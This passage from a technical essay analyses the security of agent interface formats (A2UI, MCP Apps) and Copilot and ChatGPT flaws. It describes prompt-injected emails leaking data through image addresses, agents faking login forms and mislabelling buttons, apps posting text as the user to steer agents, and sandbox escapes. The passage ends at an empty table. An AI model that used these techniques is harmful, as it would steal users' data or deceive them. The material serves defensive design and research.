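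The CSP failed as it had in EchoLeak, this time because it permitted Bing, whose image search fetches pictures from any address a caller supplies. Bing was already on the list of permitted sources that Ravia published in 2025, so closing the Teams route had left the Bing route open.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) lists SearchLeak as fixed and not exploited. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, partly because the victim had to click.

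On 3 December 2026, the EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, disclosed ReLeak, a set of three attacks on Copilot that no longer required a click. Simonovich presents them in *ReLeak* (2026) as a sequel to EchoLeak, and they again began with an email. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. Microsoft fixed the three routes between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them.

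Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) adds that the image route went through Bing. Microsoft closed it at least three months after announcing the SearchLeak fix, so the earlier repair apparently didn't stop Bing from forwarding data in every case. In *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection against such attacks, but the repeated use of Microsoft's own services in these attacks supports its complaint. A ban on outside images would have closed the Bing route, but it wouldn't have stopped the code from getting data out of a sandbox that was supposed to block outgoing traffic.

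## A2UI, where the application draws what the agent describes

A host has more control over what it displays if it draws the agent's interface itself, as it does with A2UI. Google published the format in December 2025. In *A2UI 1.0*, Motwani (2026) announced the first stable version on 11 November 2026 and named Atlassian, Bloomberg and ByteDance among the companies building with it. Google's workplace assistant, Gemini Enterprise, still supports an earlier version, 0.9.1, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌AI新协议正式发布，字节跳动已提前布局* (凤凰网科技, 2026).

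A2UI is meant for agents that run on another company's servers and so can't draw on the application's screen. Google's *Introducing A2UI* (2025) explains that applications used to accept HTML or JavaScript from such sources and confine it in an iframe, which rarely matched the rest of the application and complicated its security. An A2UI agent instead sends JSON, a text format for structured data, that names components such as Text and Button. The application's renderer reads these messages and draws only components from the application's approved catalogue, using the application's own code.

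### The Lisbon form, message by message

Suppose the hotel's agent needs the guest's name before it can turn hold h-48213 into a reservation. It can use A2A to send the travel application three messages. The first creates a surface (an area of the screen) and names a catalogue.

```
{"version": "1.0", "createSurface": {
  "surfaceId": "lisbon_booking",
  "catalogId": "travel_app_forms_v1"}}
```

The second adds the components.

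```
{"version": "1.0", "updateComponents": {
  "surfaceId": "lisbon_booking",
  "components": [
    {"id": "root", "component": "Column",
     "children": ["price", "guest", "pay"]},
    {"id": "price", "component": "Text",
     "text": {"@path": "/price"}},
    {"id": "guest", "component": "TextField",
     "label": "Guest name", "value": {"@path": "/guest"}},
    {"id": "pay_label", "component": "Text", "text": "Pay €290"},
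    {"id": "pay", "component": "Button", "child": "pay_label",
     "action": {"event": {"name": "confirm_booking",
       "context": {"hold": "h-48213",
                   "guest": {"@path": "/guest"}}}}}]}}
```

The list is flat, and components refer to each other by ID, because a language model can write a flat list piece by piece more reliably than a deeply nested structure. The entries marked `@path` point to the surface's data model, which stores values that the third message supplies.

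```
{"version": "1.0", "updateDataModel": {
  "surfaceId": "lisbon_booking",
  "value": {"price": "Two nights in Lisbon: €290", "guest": ""}}}
```

The application now shows a line of text, a text field and a button, all in its own style. As the user types a name, the renderer stores it at `/guest` on the user's device. When the user presses the button, the renderer looks up the current value and sends the hotel's agent an action.

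```
{"version": "1.0", "action": {
  "name": "confirm_booking",
  "surfaceId": "lisbon_booking",
  "sourceComponentId": "pay",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z",
  "context": {"hold": "h-48213", "guest": "Maria Costa"}}}
```

The agent can then update the form to show a confirmation, or delete the surface. This example leaves out the card details, which shouldn't go through an ordinary text field.

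### Agreeing on a catalogue

A catalogue is a file that lists components, the properties each one accepts and the functions the interface may call. It can also include instructions for the model. The application's developers pair each component with the code that draws it, as A2UI's *Catalogs* explains. The project publishes a basic catalogue of 18 components and 14 functions, which would be enough for the Lisbon form. It expects developers of most production applications to write their own, according to A2UI's *Defining Your Own Catalog*.

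The application tells the agent which catalogues it supports, and the agent chooses from that list or sends no interface. But the application can't rely on the agent to follow the list. In AG2, a framework for building agents, a mismatch produces a warning but never blocks the output. So the renderer has to enforce the catalogue itself.

Version 1.0 has stricter rules for choosing a catalogue. The renderer looks for a component in the catalogue specified for that component or, if there is none, in the surface's default catalogue. If the agent has specified neither, the renderer must not draw the component, even if the application supports only one catalogue. Version 0.8 fell back to a standard catalogue when the agent didn't specify one.

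A catalogue can also endanger the agent, because the catalogue's instructions go into the model's system prompt. The A2UI specification (2025) expected developers to build catalogues into the agent instead of downloading them, so that nobody could insert malicious text into the prompt. An application may send a whole catalogue with its request, but the agent refuses it unless configured to accept it. Developers have good reason to keep that default if their agent serves unfamiliar applications.

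#### When an unknown component arrives

Suppose the hotel's agent sends a component called RoomMap, which the travel application doesn't have. The renderer should leave it out and report the error, so the agent can try a plain list of rooms instead. The *A2UI Renderer Implementation Guide* calls for such reports, and a *Catalog Reference* for developers requires placeholder text instead of a crash. Renderers haven't always done either. In zeroasterisk's *Custom component DX friction points from integration testing*, a developer reports that a component misspelt as "YouTub" vanished without warning.

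A component that the renderer leaves out runs no code, but its absence can make a form misleading. Under A2UI's rules for use over A2A, the renderer keeps processing the other messages in a list after one fails. If the hotel's cancellation terms are in an unknown component and the payment button is in a known one, the user may be able to pay without seeing the terms. It would be safer for the application to disable the buttons on any surface it couldn't draw completely.

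### What the design prevents

A2UI keeps the agent from running its own code in the application. If an attacker takes over the hotel's agent and puts a script in the "Guest name" label, the user should see the script as text above the field. The script can't read the application's cookies or alter the rest of the screen, because the renderer never runs it.

The A2UI project promises "No code execution risk" in an introduction on its website. That holds only if the renderer treats every value it receives as data, and if no component or function in the catalogue runs code that the agent supplies. The application must also choose both the catalogue and the code behind it. And the renderer must have no flaw that lets crafted data take control of it, though any program that reads untrusted input can have such a flaw.

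Even harmless-looking data can cost the application a lot of work. The basic catalogue lets an agent supply a regular expression, a pattern for checking what the user types. With the pattern `(a+)+$`, some matching programs try every way to divide a run of n letters "a" into groups before they give up. There are

2ⁿ⁻¹

ways, so 30 letters followed by a "b" can require more than 500 million attempts and freeze the application. A2UI's current specification makes renderers reject patterns of this kind before using them, along with any longer than 256 characters.

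Wang and Tian (2026) go further in *Developer's guide to Gemini Enterprise and A2UI integration*, writing that because the application draws only approved components, a remote agent can't inject code "or steal credentials through a UI widget". They are right about code if the conditions above hold, but an agent can still steal a password by using approved components to ask the user for it.

### Deception with approved components

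The hotel's agent can ask for a password just by changing the label "Guest name" to "Confirm your travel account password". The component is still an approved TextField and the label is still text, so the message passes every format check. Google presents the native look of agent interfaces as an advantage of A2UI, but a false login form gets the same styling, which may make the trick more convincing.

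The agent can also put a misleading label on a genuine button. It could write "See more photos" on a button whose action is confirm_booking, and the renderer would display it. Pressing this button only sends a message to the agent, which could have confirmed the booking without it, so the false label gives the agent little extra power. A misleading label is dangerous when someone treats the press as the user's consent, or when the button runs a function in the application itself, such as one that pays with a saved card.

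Another version of this trick could affect people who use screen readers. An agent can give a button a separate accessibility label, and the specification requires that label to override the visible one. A screen reader could therefore read a button that shows "Pay €290" as "Cancel". This is inferred from the rules, and no test shows how often it would fool users. The application could refuse separate labels on buttons that spend money or delete something.

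#### A test of automatic detection

*AegisUI* (Uddin and Hajira, 2026) tested whether software could recognise deceptive interfaces before the application draws them. The researchers generated 4,000 interface descriptions in a format similar to A2UI, for bookings, shops, dashboards, forms and approvals. A quarter contained an attack, such as an added password field, a harmless label on a destructive button, or a display connected to private data. The researchers reduced each description to 18 numbers, including the number of components and the number of words such as "password". They trained three detectors on these numbers and held back 800 descriptions for testing.

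| Detector | Training data | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random Forest | Labelled examples of both kinds | 148 | 3 |
| Autoencoder | Harmless examples only | 147 | 39 |
| Isolation Forest | Unlabelled examples | 87 | 28 |

The Random Forest caught every interface stuffed with extra components and did well on added password fields. Mislabelled buttons were the hardest to catch. The detector divides its count of suspicious buttons by the number of components, so one false label among 20 components raises the score by only 0.05.

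These results probably overstate how well the detectors work. The detectors search for action names such as delete_account, which the researchers also used when they created the attacks. A real attacker could call the action step_2 instead. Uddin and Hajira acknowledge that their data is synthetic and that they didn't test attackers who try to evade detection.

Most of the detector's alarms would also be false if malicious forms were rare, even though its false alarm rate is low. Suppose one form in 10,000 is malicious and the detector performs as well as it did in the test. Among a million forms, it would catch 74 of the 100 malicious ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms, or roughly 68 for each attack caught. A detector like this might help an investigator decide what to inspect, but it couldn't be the main protection.

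#### Components with a fixed meaning

An application can prevent many of these deceptions by offering more specific components. Instead of a general Button, the travel application could register one called ConfirmBooking, whose only property is a hold number. The agent would send

```
{"id": "pay", "component": "ConfirmBooking", "hold": "h-48213"}
```

and the application would get the price from the hotel's booking service and write "Pay €290" on the button itself. A misled agent could still name the wrong hold, but it couldn't present a €2,900 booking as a €290 one. If the hotel itself is dishonest, its service can return a false price, so this only protects against the agent.

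Passwords and card numbers could work the same way. A card component could send the number straight to the payment company and give the agent only a reference to the payment. The travel application would then tell users that it never asks for a card or password anywhere else. But if the catalogue also has a general text field, an agent can still ask for a password in words that no filter recognises. A visible frame labelled "From the hotel's agent" would help some users notice the request, but Uddin and Hajira cite earlier phishing research in which people relied on surface cues and missed subtle inconsistencies.

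### Images, links and custom components

The basic catalogue's image, video and audio components display or play media from any address the agent supplies. An application that uses them unchanged can leak data through the address, as Copilot did.

A2UI may also allow a leak that an ordinary chat answer doesn't. The format lets an agent build text from the data model that updates as the user types. If an Image component accepts an address built this way, the agent could include the contents of a passport number field in it. The application might then request a new picture after every keystroke, sending the number to the picture's website before the user pressed a button. This is an inference from the specification's rules on updating, not a test result. The application can avoid the problem by loading pictures only from addresses it has approved in advance.

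Links have better protection, because the function that opens a web page works only when the user clicks, and the agent can't call it remotely. But the agent writes both the link's label and its destination, so a button labeled "Hotel website" can lead anywhere. The application could show the real destination before opening it.

Custom components make each application's developers responsible for more of its security. Suppose the travel application adds a HotelDescription component that accepts a string of HTML so that hotels can use bold text and tables. If the component inserts that string into the page without sanitizing it, any script in the string runs with the application's full access. The catalogue would still work as designed, since the component is approved and its property is a string, but the application would lose its main protection against scripts sent by the agent.

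The project's advice covers this in general terms. *Defining Your Own Catalog* tells developers to register only components they trust, validate properties and avoid displaying uncleaned text. The validation it describes checks a value's type, which wouldn't catch the script. An earlier A2UI guide, *Custom Component Catalogs*, also warned against giving components access to sensitive functions or credentials, and ended with a note that detailed security practices were still to be added. The specification's sample catalogue also contains a deprecated property for "legacy unescaped text content". Deprecation is only a notice to developers, so a renderer that still supports such a property is still exposed.

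Some custom components bring web pages back into the application. Wang and Tian's restaurant finder displays Google Maps in an iframe, and the server adds the map service's key so that the key never reaches the model. The project's A2UI overview states that wrapping existing components in this way "places security firmly in the developer's hands", which it presents as an advantage but which is also an accurate warning.

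### Data that returns to the agent

The button in the Lisbon form returns only the hold number and the guest's name. An agent can request more by setting the sendDataModel option when it creates a surface. The application then attaches the surface's entire data model to every message it sends that agent. If a user fills in an optional phone number and then types "are there any cheaper rooms?" in the chat, the application sends the phone number along with the question.

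The specification states that "data cannot leak to other agents" because the application sends the data model only to the agent that created the surface. This covers only what the application sends, and once the hotel's agent has the phone number, that agent can pass it to anyone. Users would be better protected if the application kept sensitive entries out of the data model, as the card component does.

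Version 1.0 may also let typed text leave the device before the user presses a button. An interface can now call functions that run on the agent's server, for example to check whether a room is still free. If the renderer has no code for a function, it normally sends the call and its arguments to the agent. An agent could connect a line of text to an invented function and pass it the contents of the name field. The renderer would then send the agent each new version of the name as the user typed. Elsewhere, the specification describes typed input as staying on the device until the user takes an action.

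This conclusion also comes from the specification, and a particular renderer may behave differently. Applications can prevent the problem by rejecting functions that their catalogues don't list and marking the listed ones as requiring a click. It doesn't arise in version 0.9.1, where functions run only in the application.

Data can also reach the wrong agent when agents share a screen. A weather agent that learns the ID lisbon_booking could send new components for that surface, replacing the hotel's button or adding a field of its own. Under the specification, an agent may change an existing surface only if it has permission. The application therefore has to treat the surface ID like a hold number, recording which agent owns each surface and checking this with every update.

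### Checking the button press again

As with a tool call, any program with a valid credential could have sent the confirm_booking action without showing anyone a form. A2UI lets an agent disable the button until the user has filled in the required fields, but this doesn't stop a program from sending the action directly.

| Part of the message | Where it came from | What the hotel should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
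| The action's name | The hotel's agent, when it wrote the form | Accept only known actions, and check that this caller may take them |
| The hold number | The hotel's agent, when it wrote the form | Look up the hold's owner, price and expiry in its own records |
| The guest's name | The user, if the application is honest | Treat it as a stranger's text, which could contain an instruction for a model |
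| The time of the press | The application's clock | Use its own clock for deadlines |
| An optional description of what the user did | The hotel's agent, when it wrote the form | Never treat it as the user's own words |

The hotel's agent wrote the hold number, but the travel application could have changed it, as with requestState. The hotel also has to make sure two quick presses don't produce two charges.

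Microsoft gives similar advice for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to the applications people use and often carries A2UI messages. The receiving server should keep a list of valid tool names, check the parameters and verify that the client is allowed to use the tool. AG-UI has no authorisation mechanism, so a developer who relies on the protocol for authorisation will leave the service open to unauthorised use.

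Even a careful hotel can't tell from the action what the user saw. The standard message identifies the button but doesn't include its label, which the agent can change while the form is on screen. If a user complains that the button was labelled "Hold for free", the message can't show whether it was. A2UI does allow extra metadata with an action, including signed statements from the application, so the travel application could sign the label and price it was showing when the user pressed the button. The signature would be good evidence if a misled agent had supplied a false label, but not if the application itself was dishonest, because it could sign a label it never displayed.

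### What a fixed catalogue costs

An agent limited to a catalogue can show only what the application's developers have prepared for. If the hotel wants guests to choose a room from a floor plan, and the travel application has no component for that, the guests get a list. Google acknowledged this limitation from the start, writing that A2UI gives the application more control over styling "at the expense of the agent".

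*ABRA* (2026), which proposes a different kind of agent interface, argues that the limit goes beyond styling. A catalogue lets agents reuse components, but a richer interaction often needs a new component or more code in the application. A floor plan, for example, needs code that treats dragging across three rooms as booking all of them. Every application that offers this has to add that code and make sure it handles hostile input correctly.

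*Software as Content* (2026) says A2UI avoids the risks of sending code between parties that don't trust each other, but objects that the interface still disappears with each new turn of the conversation. This objection applies less to A2UI than to some other formats, because a surface stays until the agent deletes it, and the agent can keep updating it as the task goes on. Since version 1.0, a form can also request fresh information from the agent's server without a new message from the user.

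General components are more expressive but make deception easier. With Text, TextField and Button, an agent can build almost any form, including a false login page. ConfirmBooking is much harder to misuse because it can do only one thing. The number of components in a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of its safety. An application could reasonably let agents combine general components to compare hotels or draw charts, but require specific ones for payments, logins and deletions. That restriction would do little harm, because a payment form gains little from an original design.

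## MCP Apps, where a tool server's web page runs in a sandbox

With MCP Apps, the hotel-search company can offer a clickable floor plan even if the travel application has no component for one. The company's tool server supplies a web page with its own code, which the application runs in a sandboxed iframe. The application's developers don't have to prepare for every kind of interface, but their application runs another company's code next to the user's conversation.

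Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef developed this approach in MCP-UI, a project that Shopify, Hugging Face and the software company Postman adopted. On 6 October 2025, OpenAI released a preview of its Apps SDK, a toolkit for putting applications inside ChatGPT (Barthelet, 2026, *Why MCP and ChatGPT Apps Use Double Iframes*). Server developers then needed separate versions for MCP-UI and the Apps SDK. That November, *SEP-1865* (Salomon, Yosef and colleagues, 2025), written with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a common format. The format became MCP's first official extension, and the MCP project announced support in Claude, ChatGPT, Visual Studio Code and the open-source agent Goose. The project lists a stable version dated 26 January 2026 and a development draft. The rules below come from the draft, so some may change before the next stable version.

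### From declaration to display

Suppose the hotel-search company adds a tool called choose_room. Its entry in the server's list of tools includes the address of a template, the web page that will display the tool's results.

```
{"name": "choose_room",
 "description": "Let the user pick a room on a floor plan",
 "inputSchema": {"type": "object"},
 "_meta": {"ui": {"resourceUri": "ui://hotel-search/floor-plan"}}}
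```

An address that begins with `ui://` refers to a page that the tool server supplies over MCP. The travel application can fetch the page as soon as it has the list, so it can review the page before anyone calls the tool.

MCP-UI had let a server return a page together with a tool's result. Salomon and colleagues chose to have servers declare pages in advance, partly because this makes review easier. They suggest that hosts look for obviously malicious patterns, warn users about suspicious pages and keep a hash of each page, but they require none of this.

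A review can also miss changes to a page's security settings or scripts. The server may send the settings both in its list of resources and with the page, and those sent with the page take precedence. A host that approved the listed settings therefore has to check again when it fetches the page. A hash of the page doesn't cover a script loaded from an outside address, and whoever controls that address can change the script later.

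When the agent calls choose_room, the application puts the page in a frame. The page sends a message listing the features it supports, and the application replies with details such as the colour theme, language and time zone. Once the page signals that it is ready, the application passes it the tool's arguments, then passes it the result when the server returns one.

A tool's result can contain text for the model and structured data for the page. The structured data stays out of the model's context so that a long list of hotel rooms doesn't fill the conversation. A dishonest server could describe a room as refundable in the text for the model but show the user different terms on the page.

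If the user clicks room 12, the page asks the application to call hold_room, and the application decides whether to forward the call to the tool server. The page can also add text to the model's context, post a chat message, or ask the application to open a link or save a file. The page sends all these requests with postMessage, the browser's function for sending data between frames.

### Why there are two frames

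A host can put a page in a frame by giving the browser either the page's HTML or its web address. Barthelet explains why neither is enough by itself, using ChatGPT as the example.

If the host supplies the HTML and adds no sandbox, the frame gets the host's origin and CSP. Master.dev's *Building an Isolated Preview for AI-Generated HTML* tested a frame like this and found that its code could read the surrounding page, escape the frame and contact outside addresses. In ChatGPT, an app's scripts wouldn't run, because ChatGPT's policy requires every script to carry a code generated for that page load. If OpenAI relaxed the policy, the scripts would run and could read ChatGPT's stored data.

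A sandbox that gives the frame no usable origin would protect that data, but the app couldn't save anything, because browsers store cookies and saved settings by origin. Loading the page from its developer's website would give it an origin, but ChatGPT would then have to add every developer's address to the list of sites it may embed. Casas, in *I Reverse Engineered ChatGPT Apps Iframe Sandbox*, describes the same obstacle at Postman, where nobody could list every future app in advance.

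The solution is to put one frame inside another. The host loads a small, fixed page from a domain reserved for apps into an outer frame. It then sends the app's HTML to that page, which places it in an inner frame. The inner frame takes its origin from the outer one, so the app can save data without having the host's origin. Casas developed this design for Postman with Salomon and Yosef, then found the same one in ChatGPT. He says it is common practice for untrusted pages, and Barthelet points to Facebook's app marketplace as an earlier example.

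Salomon and colleagues require this arrangement for any host that is itself a web page. The host and the outer frame must have different origins. The outer frame passes messages between the app and the host, and it must be allowed to run scripts and keep its own origin. A desktop application can put the app in a single sandboxed frame.

The app shares the outer frame's origin, so its scripts can usually reach into that frame. The barrier between the outer frame and the host is therefore what protects the conversation. If the CSP covered only the inner page, the app could make the outer page send a request that the policy forbids. The host can prevent this by delivering the CSP with the outer page, before any of the app's code runs.

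Apps from different companies also need protection from each other, but the draft requires only that their origin differ from the host's. It describes the default origin as typically one per conversation. If a host gave the floor plan and a weather app the same origin, the weather app could read the floor plan's saved data, and perhaps what the user was typing into it. Hosts can avoid this by giving each server its own subdomain. Model Context Protocol's *CSP & CORS* shows how a server can calculate one for Claude:

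first 32 hexadecimal digits of SHA-256(server address) + `.claudemcpcontent.com`

Two servers with different addresses then get different origins, and each server keeps the same origin from one conversation to the next.

### One declared address

If the server declares no outside addresses, Salomon and colleagues require the host to apply a default CSP that blocks everything it doesn't specifically permit.

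| What the page uses | Permitted sources |
| --- | --- |
| Scripts and styles | The app's own origin, or inline (written into the page itself) |
| Images, audio and video | The app's own origin, or data included in the page as text |
| Connections that scripts open | None |
| Anything else, such as nested frames | None |

The app can run its code and draw its interface, but its scripts can't fetch anything from the internet.

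Model Context Protocol's *Interface McpUiResourceCsp* gives servers four lists for declaring exceptions. They cover connections, files such as scripts and images, nested frames, and the base address for relative links. Suppose the floor plan needs current prices, so the hotel-search company declares one address for connections:

```
"csp": {"connectDomains": ["https://prices.hotel-search.example"]}
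```

The host adds this address to the permitted connections and leaves the other restrictions in place. The page also has a form for the guest's name and passport number.

| What the app tries to do | Result | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run a script written into its page | Allowed | The policy permits inline scripts |
| Fetch prices from prices.hotel-search.example | Allowed, if that service lets the app read its replies | The server declared the address for connections |
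| Show a photo from the same address | Blocked | The server didn't declare the address for images |
| Embed a street map from maps.example | Blocked | The server declared no nested frames |
| Send the passport number to reviews.example | Blocked | The server didn't declare this address |
| Send the passport number to prices.hotel-search.example | Allowed | The browser checks the address, not the content |

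The condition in the price row refers to cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets a service specify which origins may read its replies. CORS protects the service, but it doesn't prevent leaks, because a dishonest service can accept every origin.

Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps Overview* states that the restrictive default "prevents data exfiltration to undeclared servers". Even if that were always true, the protection would be limited, because the tool server writes the declaration. A malicious server can declare an address where it collects passport numbers, and a host can display the app without breaking any rule. The host must block undeclared addresses and should warn users when an app needs outside access, but refusing a declared address is optional ("may").

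If D is the set of addresses the server declares and H is the set the host permits, the app can contact only

D ∩ H.

If the host has no list of its own, H contains every address, so the host enforces a rule written entirely by the server.

The promise also has exceptions, because an app can ask the host to make requests that the CSP doesn't cover. For example, it can ask the host to open a web address that contains the passport number. The draft has an error message for links that the user refuses to open, but it doesn't require the host to ask the user first. An app can also request a download by giving the host an address to fetch. The host should ask the user to confirm the download, and if it fetches the file from inside a company network, it needs the same SSRF protection as a tool server. The draft's rules allow both kinds of request, but a careful host can block these routes.

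Developers also have a reason to declare too many addresses, because a missing address breaks the app while an unnecessary one causes no visible problem. Barthelet reports that ChatGPT's developer mode used to ignore the CSP, so some developers learned of missing addresses only when OpenAI rejected their app or it failed in use. In a forum post titled *MCP Apps open standard migration*, a developer reports having to declare addresses in an OpenAI field as well as the standard one before ChatGPT would load the app's files. The draft's example includes an entry that allows every subdomain of Cloudflare, the kind of broad permission that made EchoLeak possible. Barthelet's company, Alpic, offers a tool that identifies the missing address during development, so developers have less reason to guess.

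### Which tools an app can call

A server can mark each tool as usable by the model, the app or both. The host must leave app-only tools out of the list it gives the model and reject an app's call to any tool that isn't marked for apps. An app can call only its own server's tools, so a floor-plan app can't send email through the user's mail server.

App-only tools are useful for actions the model doesn't need to see, such as refreshing prices. But a model monitoring for suspicious behaviour wouldn't see those calls. The host's log is a better record, because every call passes through the host.

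If a tool has no declaration, both the model and the app can call it. When a developer adds a floor plan page to an existing server, the page's scripts can therefore call the server's other tools, including any that cancel bookings, unless the developer restricts those tools. The server still needs its own checks, because a program with a valid token can call an app-only tool without displaying the app.

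The draft is stricter about confining the app than about involving the user.

| Matter | Host must | Host should or may |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display | Use a sandboxed frame | Should make the frame's boundary clear |
| Outside addresses | Block undeclared ones | Should warn the user; may refuse declared ones |
| Tool calls | Reject calls to tools not marked for apps | May ask the user first |
| Chat messages from the app | No specific duty | May ask the user first |
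| Text for the model's context | No specific duty | May show it to the user |
| Downloads | No specific duty | Should ask the user first |
| Camera, microphone and location | No specific duty | May grant the app's request |

The most important gap is that the extension makes approval of an app's tool calls optional, while the core MCP specification requires consent before a host invokes any tool. A host's developers could conclude that a user who opens an app has agreed to every call it makes.

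The host has to ask the user for approval through a prompt outside the app's frame, because a click inside the app can't count as approval. The app draws its own buttons, and its scripts can request hold_room without any click. The host receives the same request whether or not the user clicked.

Still, requiring approval for every call would make many apps unusable. A panel that updates prices every five seconds would produce 720 prompts an hour. The host could instead let an app read data freely and ask the user before the app changes anything or spends money. The host would need its own record of which tools can do either, since it shouldn't rely on an unfamiliar server's labels.

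### Stored scripts

An outsider can attack an honest company's app by hiding a script in the data the app displays. Zavodchik and colleagues expect this old web flaw, called stored cross-site scripting, to appear in MCP Apps.

Suppose a guest puts a script in a review of the Lisbon hotel, and the floor-plan page inserts reviews as HTML. The script runs for anyone who opens the page. The CSP doesn't stop it, because the policy permits inline scripts and the browser can't tell the guest's script from the developer's. Checking the template in advance wouldn't help much, since the script arrives later, with the tool's result.

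The sandbox keeps the script from reading the rest of the conversation or the travel application's cookies. But the script can read the passport number in the form, change the displayed price and call any tool the app can call. Zavodchik and colleagues write that the script could also send stolen data to the attacker's servers. In the example above, the browser would block a direct request to those servers because the tool server declared only its price service. The attacker would need another way to send the data, such as a link the host opens without asking the user, or a tool that publishes reviews.

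The app's developer can prevent the attack by inserting reviews into the page as plain text. The page is the receiver in this case, because its code determines whether a review is displayed or run. Zavodchik and colleagues describe the risk but don't report an attack on a real app, and Kale repeats the warning without testing it. The risk is still plausible, because web developers have made the mistake of letting pages run untrusted text for decades.

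### Screens that imitate the host

Pik warns that an app in Visual Studio Code could show a page identical to the editor's own login prompt and collect the developer's password. An application that uses A2UI can leave password fields out of its catalogue, but an MCP app can draw any field.

Several features of MCP Apps make it easier for an app to imitate the host's interface. The host can share its colours and fonts so that the app's pages match. An app can also ask to appear without a border or to fill the screen, though the host can refuse full screen. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that apps can display misleading content, and they advise hosts to show clearly where the sandbox begins.

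A host could show the server's name in a strip outside the frame, where the app can't cover it, and keep the strip visible in full-screen mode. It could also handle all logins in a separate browser window, so that users learn never to type a password into an app. Some users would miss both signals, but both would be reliable for anyone who checks.

Pik also argues that a sandbox escape inside an editor would be "a full IDE compromise", exposing source code and the terminal, but she reports no test of this. An attacker would gain less in an editor where the part that displays apps cannot open files or run commands.

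### Text the app adds to the conversation

An app can store text for the model to read on its next turn, and each update replaces the app's previous one. If the user picks room 12 on the floor plan and then types "is breakfast included?", the model can use that text to identify the room. The Model Context Protocol launch announcement says apps can do this "quietly". Hosts may show the user these updates but don't have to.

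An app can also post a message in the chat. The message has the role "user", and the host should keep that role when it adds the message to the conversation. The model may then read the app's text as the user's own words.

This gives an app a way around the limit on tool calls. The floor plan can't call the mail server, but it can post a message asking the agent to email the booking details to someone. The agent has access to the mail server and may follow the request. CaMeL's separate planning model wouldn't help if the host passed the message to it as a trusted user request.

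The greater danger in letting an app send text to the model is that the host can give that text the user's authority. The tool server could already send text to the model through its tool descriptions and results. A host could reduce the risk by labelling the text with the app's name and treating it like any other outside material. If an app tries to post as the user, the host could put the text in the message box and wait for the user to send it.

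### Flaws in ChatGPT's previews

Two flaws in ChatGPT's Preview feature show how code can get around a frame's restrictions. Preview displays HTML from a conversation as a small web page. It isn't part of MCP Apps, but it also runs untrusted pages in sandboxed frames.

The Hacker News' *A Shared ChatGPT Link Could Run Attacker Code in Your Session* (2026) describes a flaw found by the security company Parameter. A victim who opened a shared conversation and clicked Preview once could give an attacker access to their ChatGPT account. In a later version, opening the link was enough.

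The sandbox worked, but the shared conversation also contained an interactive graph, which loaded a mathematics library into the main ChatGPT page. The library's on-screen keyboard accepted messages from any frame, and those messages could contain HTML. The preview sent it HTML that added a frame with ChatGPT's own origin to the main page. ChatGPT's CSP blocked inline scripts but allowed scripts from YouTube, so the researchers used a YouTube script to run their code. They could then list recent conversations and read a private one.

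Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October 2026. OpenAI reproduced the attack, raised the flaw's severity to the highest level and had changed the site to reject the messages by 26 October. It paid Parameter $5,000. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, considers that "a bit cheap" for a flaw this serious. Parameter tested only its own accounts and reported no real attacks.

A host that supports MCP Apps could make the same mistake, because any program on its main page can listen for messages from frames. Salomon and colleagues say hosts should validate every message from an app, but a host's developers may not know that a library they installed is also listening. The developers would have to check each library that accepts messages or keep such libraries off the page that contains the apps.

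Apps also have to check who sent each message. The draft's sample code for an app that communicates without the official library omits this check. If the hotel-search company copied that code, another frame in the conversation might be able to send the floor plan a false price. The app could prevent this by accepting messages only from the frame directly around it.

*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the second flaw, found by Check Point, another security company. ChatGPT intercepted a preview's attempts to open a new window, but the frame's browser permissions still allowed new windows and let them open without the sandbox's restrictions. A page could bypass this interception by creating another frame inside itself and using that frame's unmodified window-opening function.

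An attacker could use such a window to send out chat data, even if the user had turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional setting meant to reduce these leaks. This required no click in the desktop application. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026. The weak check was in the page's own scripts, where untrusted code could find another copy of the function that opens windows. Removing the frame's permission to open windows would have made the browser block the window whichever copy the page used. MCP Apps has a separate request for opening links, so hosts have little reason to let apps open windows themselves.

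### Code that runs on the server

The browser's sandbox protects the user but not the server, and some tool servers run outside code to build an interface. *Prefab UI sandbox escape fixed in 0.21.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports a flaw in Prefab UI, a toolkit with an optional feature that runs Python code supplied by the caller. The feature ran this code in a sandbox on the server, but the sandbox had broad access to files and the network, so a caller could reach the server's files and run code that persisted on the machine.

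The flaw affected versions 0.14.0 to 0.20.2 and scored 10.0 out of 10 for severity on servers that had the feature turned on and required no login. With a login required, it still scored 9.9 for a caller with permission to use the tools. PrefectHQ, which maintains Prefab UI, released the fix on 26 October 2026 but didn't label it as a security fix in the release notes. The public vulnerability record appeared on 1 November, so for six days operators had little indication that the update was urgent.

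## Experiments on checking actions where they take effect

A host can fully confine a tool server's page and still forward a booking request that the hotel should refuse. An action takes effect only when a service changes a record, sends a message or takes a payment. That change can be wrong even if every earlier check passed, because the request took another route or something changed after the check. Several research groups have recently tested what happens at the point where an action takes effect.

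### An agent in front of a flawed service

In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether customers' agents would refuse to attack a service that a company had opened to them. They used 44 known flaws in twelve families of web applications, including WordPress plugins, the online shop PrestaShop and practice applications with deliberate flaws. The attacker in the tests is the user, who already knows how to exploit the flaw and asks an agent to do it.

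The researchers ran each attack in three ways: directly on the website, with a script that called tools made for agents, and with an agent that called the same tools. The application, its data and the attacker's account stayed the same, so any difference came from the tools or the agent. The researchers built three versions of the tools from lists of legitimate tasks, without looking at the flaws. The first had a tool for each operation in the application's documentation. The second had a tool for each complete task, with a limited set of inputs. The third had a single tool that took a plain-language request, which a model on the server turned into one of a fixed set of operations. These are the results with Claude Code as the agent.

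| Tools offered to the agent | Attacks that worked, of 44 | Legitimate workflows available, of 50 | Legitimate attempts completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
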